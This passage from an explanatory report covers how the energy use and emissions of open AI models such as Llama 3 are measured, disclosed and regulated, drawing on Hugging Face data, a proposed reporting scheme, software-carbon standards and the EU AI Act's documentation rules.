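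| Person running it at home | Readings from a plug-in meter | Optional readings, which would improve estimates of home use |

Under this division, each actor reports only the computing it did or bought, and the trainer keeps the whole training footprint.

Hosts hold the most valuable unpublished data, because they know how many tokens each model processes. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* ranks the information customers need from hosts and lists as essential the model's name, its energy per thousand tokens, its location-based and market-based emissions per million tokens, and the region where it runs. Cloud companies do not yet provide all of this. The console that AWS launched in April 2026 breaks emissions down by service and region but not by token, and Microsoft's dashboard has no separate line for AI services.

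A company that runs Llama 3 on its own servers can meter everything itself. This is one advantage of open models, since a customer of a closed service depends on what the provider chooses to disclose.

### How little people disclose

Hugging Face added its emissions field in 2022. *Hugging Carbon* found 2,422 entries among about 2.1 million repositories, or 0.12 percent. Fewer than 200 repositories gave further details about energy or emissions in their text.

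The share has since fallen. *AI model cards in carbon.txt and an AI Sustainability Directory* (Irani, 2026) describes a searchable list of these entries from the Green Web Foundation, a non-profit. The list covers just over 2,500 of Hugging Face's 2.7 million models, or 0.09 percent. Hugging Face therefore gained about 600,000 models while the number of emissions entries grew by roughly a hundred. About 650 entries also break the site's formatting rules, so software cannot read them reliably.

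These percentages exaggerate the problem, because many repositories are copies or conversions that involved no training. But even on *Hugging Carbon*'s list of 5,227 popular models, which excludes copies, only 15 disclose their electricity use.

Raza and colleagues audited ten model cards. All ten gave the model's lineage, including the five for derivatives, which had no environmental figures, so uploaders do fill in some fields. Four of the five base models had emissions figures, but that rate is not typical, because three of the five came from Meta, which publishes training emissions for its Llama releases. The other two were BLOOM, which BigScience documented in detail, and Mistral 7B, which has no published figure.

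A few companies have begun to publish more. The consultancy Sodali reports in *Getting a grasp on your company's AI emissions* that Salesforce started adding energy and carbon figures to its model cards in 2026. Salesforce uses the AI Energy Score method, so its figures probably overstate the energy use of a busy service.

### Data and Impact Accounting

Raza and colleagues propose that developers attach a short standard record to every model, under a scheme they call Data and Impact Accounting. For training, the record has six parts:

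- the type and number of processors;
- the duration in GPU-hours;
- the method of estimation, such as direct measurement or calculation from the hardware;
- the water used, or the data centre's rate per kilowatt-hour;
- the carbon intensity of the electricity, or at least the region;
- the model's lineage.

Developers cannot track how other people use an open model, so under the scheme they would instead publish the results of a standard energy test on a named processor, along with details that let others estimate the energy use of their own set-ups. Hosts and hubs could voluntarily report total tokens and downloads.

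The paper's example is a four-hour QLoRA run on the smaller Llama 3, using one processor in an Amazon data centre region in Virginia. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized model.

| Field | Entry | Data-quality label |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3 8B | |
| Method | QLoRA | |
| Hardware | One A100 processor | |
| Duration | 4.0 GPU-hours | |
| Electricity | 1.76 kWh | Measured |
| Emissions | 0.70 kg CO2e | Estimated from region (0.4 kg per kWh) |
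| Water | 3.2 to 7.0 litres | Estimated from default rates (1.8 to 4.0 litres per kWh) |
| Region | us-east-1 | |
| Tool | CodeCarbon 2.4.1 | |

The labels let people who add up records give less weight to rough estimates. But the electricity label in this example is wrong, and a dashboard that used it would treat an assumption as a meter reading. The 1.76 kWh comes from multiplying the processor's rated 400 watts by four hours and a PUE of 1.1. If the processor drew 60 to 80 percent of its rated power, as Raza and colleagues assume elsewhere, the result would be 1.1 to 1.4 kWh.

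The record would be easier to check if it included the number of training tokens. At 35 percent of its peak speed, an A100 can train an adapter for this model on roughly 30 to 50 million tokens in four hours, so a developer who reported a billion tokens in that time would have made a mistake. It would also be useful to include the GPU-hours of failed and unpublished runs, which the example leaves out.

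The base-model field links each record to its parent, which is how the Vector Institute's dashboard can add up a whole family.

Raza and colleagues expect adoption in four phases. Major laboratories and conferences would first make reporting normal. Training software would then record emissions by default, hubs would publish totals, and finally model pages would carry optional badges. They aim for major open releases to include the record by 2027.

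They also answer several objections. One is that reporting burdens small teams, since a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice once conferences or funders expect it. They reply that rough estimates are acceptable, that a record takes less than five minutes, and that conferences and funders should introduce any such expectations gradually. The reply is convincing if software fills in the record, but less so for a volunteer who converts dozens of models by hand.

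Exempting small jobs would solve most of the problem with little loss of accuracy. In the hypothetical mix of 50,000 Llama 3 derivatives, full fine-tunes made up a tenth of the models but used 84 percent of the computing.

Another objection is that developers will understate their figures. Raza and colleagues cite research showing that companies' voluntary environmental reports are often incomplete and selective. They answer that the aim is to find orders of magnitude, and that anyone can compare a claim with an estimate from the hardware and running time. This would catch careless errors, like the text-moderation model whose card lists 0.04 grams, but not a developer who also understates the GPU-hours or who publishes nothing.

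The most serious objection to voluntary disclosure is that it is too weak to change what companies do. Raza and colleagues cite evidence that voluntary carbon disclosure programmes have had limited effect on emissions, and agree that transparency is not enough. But they argue that transparency has to come first, as it did with nutrition labels and fuel-economy ratings, which led to standards and eventually policy.

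Hugging Face's experience suggests that even disclosure will not become common if it is voluntary. Four years after the emissions field appeared, only about one model in a thousand has an entry. Automatic recording is more promising because training software already writes many model cards.

Raza and colleagues do not name any laboratory, conference or hub that has adopted the scheme. The dashboard comes from the Vector Institute, where they all work.

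### Standards for software, websites and company inventories

The Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity is also the international standard ISO/IEC 21031:2024. It expresses a footprint as a rate:

intensity = (electricity × carbon intensity + embodied emissions) ÷ units of service

Suppose the small firm runs its 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, which handles 8 requests a second at 0.021 Wh each on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh. Electricity causes 0.0084 grams of emissions per request. Manufacturing the hardware adds 13 grams per GPU-hour, or about 0.0005 grams per request when spread over the 28,800 requests handled in that hour. The intensity is therefore about 0.009 grams per request, excluding electricity used outside the GPU. If customers send twice as many requests at the same intensity, the firm's emissions double, so it should publish its total emissions as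 well.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that the foundation's version for AI, ratified in 2025, specifies how customers should structure their accounts but not what providers must disclose. A customer who follows it correctly may still have to guess the host's energy use.

The Green Web Foundation's carbon.txt is a file on a company's website that lists the company's sustainability documents in a form software can read. Version 0.5, from 2026, lets a developer link to a model's card, and the foundation's software then extracts the emissions field.

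The link adds no new data. The field covers training emissions and a few details such as location and hardware, but not electricity, training time or water. Companies that only use a model also have no agreed way yet to list it, which Irani describes as an open question.

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has published guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, including advice on choosing models. ISO and IEC are drafting further standards. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* counts more than a dozen groups that say they are working on standards for AI emissions, and finds that none of their work has been widely adopted.

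Companies that use AI mostly follow the GHG Protocol, which has no specific rule for AI. Its revision of scope 2 is not due until 2027. For scope 3, its working group has proposed specifications for the carbon intensity of software. These would formally place cloud and AI services in the category for purchased goods and services, but the work was still under way in 2026.

In the meantime, companies have to choose among unofficial methods. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, from the carbon-accounting software company Watershed, uses the provider's own figures if they are available, token counts if they are not, and spending as a last resort. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) proposes four tiers. It has a term for the final training runs and a separate line for all model development. It also counts data-centre construction and the emissions from producing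 fuel and delivering it to power stations, so the two methods can give different results for the same tokens.

Default values can mislead companies that use small open models. Suppose the bank pays a large cloud company to answer 900 million requests with the 8-billion model, each with 210 tokens in and 210 out. Watershed's defaults are 0.32 Wh per thousand input tokens, 0.96 Wh per thousand output tokens and a PUE of 1.10:

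(0.21 × 0.32 + 0.21 × 0.96) × 1.10 = 0.30 Wh per request

The default gives a total of 266 MWh. Using the measured 0.021 Wh instead, multiplied by 1.72 to cover the rest of the server, idle time and the building, gives about 33 MWh. The default is eight times higher because it comes from Google's figure for Gemini, a much larger service. The white paper itself advises companies that use small models to rely on measured or supplier figures.

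It is unclear whether Meta should report emissions from other people's use of Llama 3. The GHG Protocol has a scope 3 category for the use of products a company sells, and *Accounting for Scope 3 Use-Phase Emissions for Software Companies* (Levy et al., 2026) examines how software makers should account for such emissions. Meta gives the weights away and has no data on most of their use. It could publish an estimate with a wide range, but should keep it separate from the emissions it can measure.

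### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that has not measured it can estimate it from the computing used.

This documentation is not public. Providers must show it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, or to national authorities.

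Many open models are exempt from the documentation duty, so their providers do not have to document energy use. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the exemption covers models released under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute them, provided the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The accounting firm BDO explains in *Navigating the AI Act* that the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and that exempt providers must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content.

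The legal category does not include all open models. Llama 3's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and Mistral Large 2's licence restricts commercial use, so neither model is likely to qualify. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so those without systemic risk should be exempt.

The act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3 70B, at about 6.3 × 10²⁴, is below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so Meta would have to document the model's energy use whatever its licence.

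Most fine-tuners have no duty to document energy use either. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama 3 on 150 million tokens uses about one hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train it.

The EU amended the act in 2026, but none of the 43 changes alters the rules in Article 53 or Annex XI. The amending regulation, 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July and is published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The Commission keeps its power under Article 53(5) to set methods for measuring energy, which could make providers' figures comparable.

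The documentation duty has applied to new models since August 2025. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that negotiators kept 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Since then, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

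The power to fine model providers comes from Article 101 of the original act. One online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, attributes it to the new Articles 75a to 75d, but those cover AI systems, such as a chatbot built by the same company as its model.

Other laws cover companies or buildings. California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act and the EU's sustainability reporting directive require large companies to report their emissions, but not for each model. A 2024 EU regulation makes data centres report their water use. *Hugging Carbon* cites a 2025 California bill, AB 222, as a sign of progress. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024, a US Senate bill, would have set up a voluntary reporting system, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

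None of these laws requires the developer of an open model to publish the model's energy use. An obvious reform would be for the EU to make the existing energy figure public and remove the open-source exemption for that item. This would add little work for large developers, since they already track their GPU-hours. Small developers could estimate energy use from the computing resources they used, as Annex XI allows.

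### A checklist for a published footprint

In *Managing AI's Environmental Impacts*, the consultancy BSR warns companies not to present a narrow measure, such as energy per token, as a product's complete footprint. The questions below help readers spot this and other problems. The last column applies them to Meta's figure of 2,290 tonnes for Llama 3, which is a reasonable guide to the scale of the final training runs but not to the model's total footprint.

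| Question | Warning sign | Meta's figure for Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Which activities does it cover? | "Training" with no mention of experiments | Final runs only |
| Does it give kilowatt-hours? | Only tonnes | No, only GPU-hours and tonnes |
| Did someone meter the energy? | A "measured" value that equals rated power × time | No, Meta assumed full rated power |
| What equipment does it include? | Only the processors | Processors, and perhaps cooling |
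| Which emission factor does it use? | Zero tonnes, or only a market-based figure | Location-based, but Meta did not state the factor |
| Do the numbers fit together? | An implied carbon intensity above 1 kg per kWh | Yes, about 0.4 kg per kWh |
| Does it include water and manufacturing? | Water withdrawn presented as water consumed | Neither |
| If it is per request, what is a typical request? | A median multiplied up to a total | Meta gave no figure for use |
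| Does it name parent models and count each once? | A merged model that includes its base twice | Not applicable, since Llama 3 is a base model |
| If it claims savings, compared with what? | No evidence that anyone cancelled a run | Meta says others need not repeat the training, but names no avoided run |
| Who checked it, and what period does it cover? | No date, method or outside review | Meta's own calculation for runs before April 2024 |
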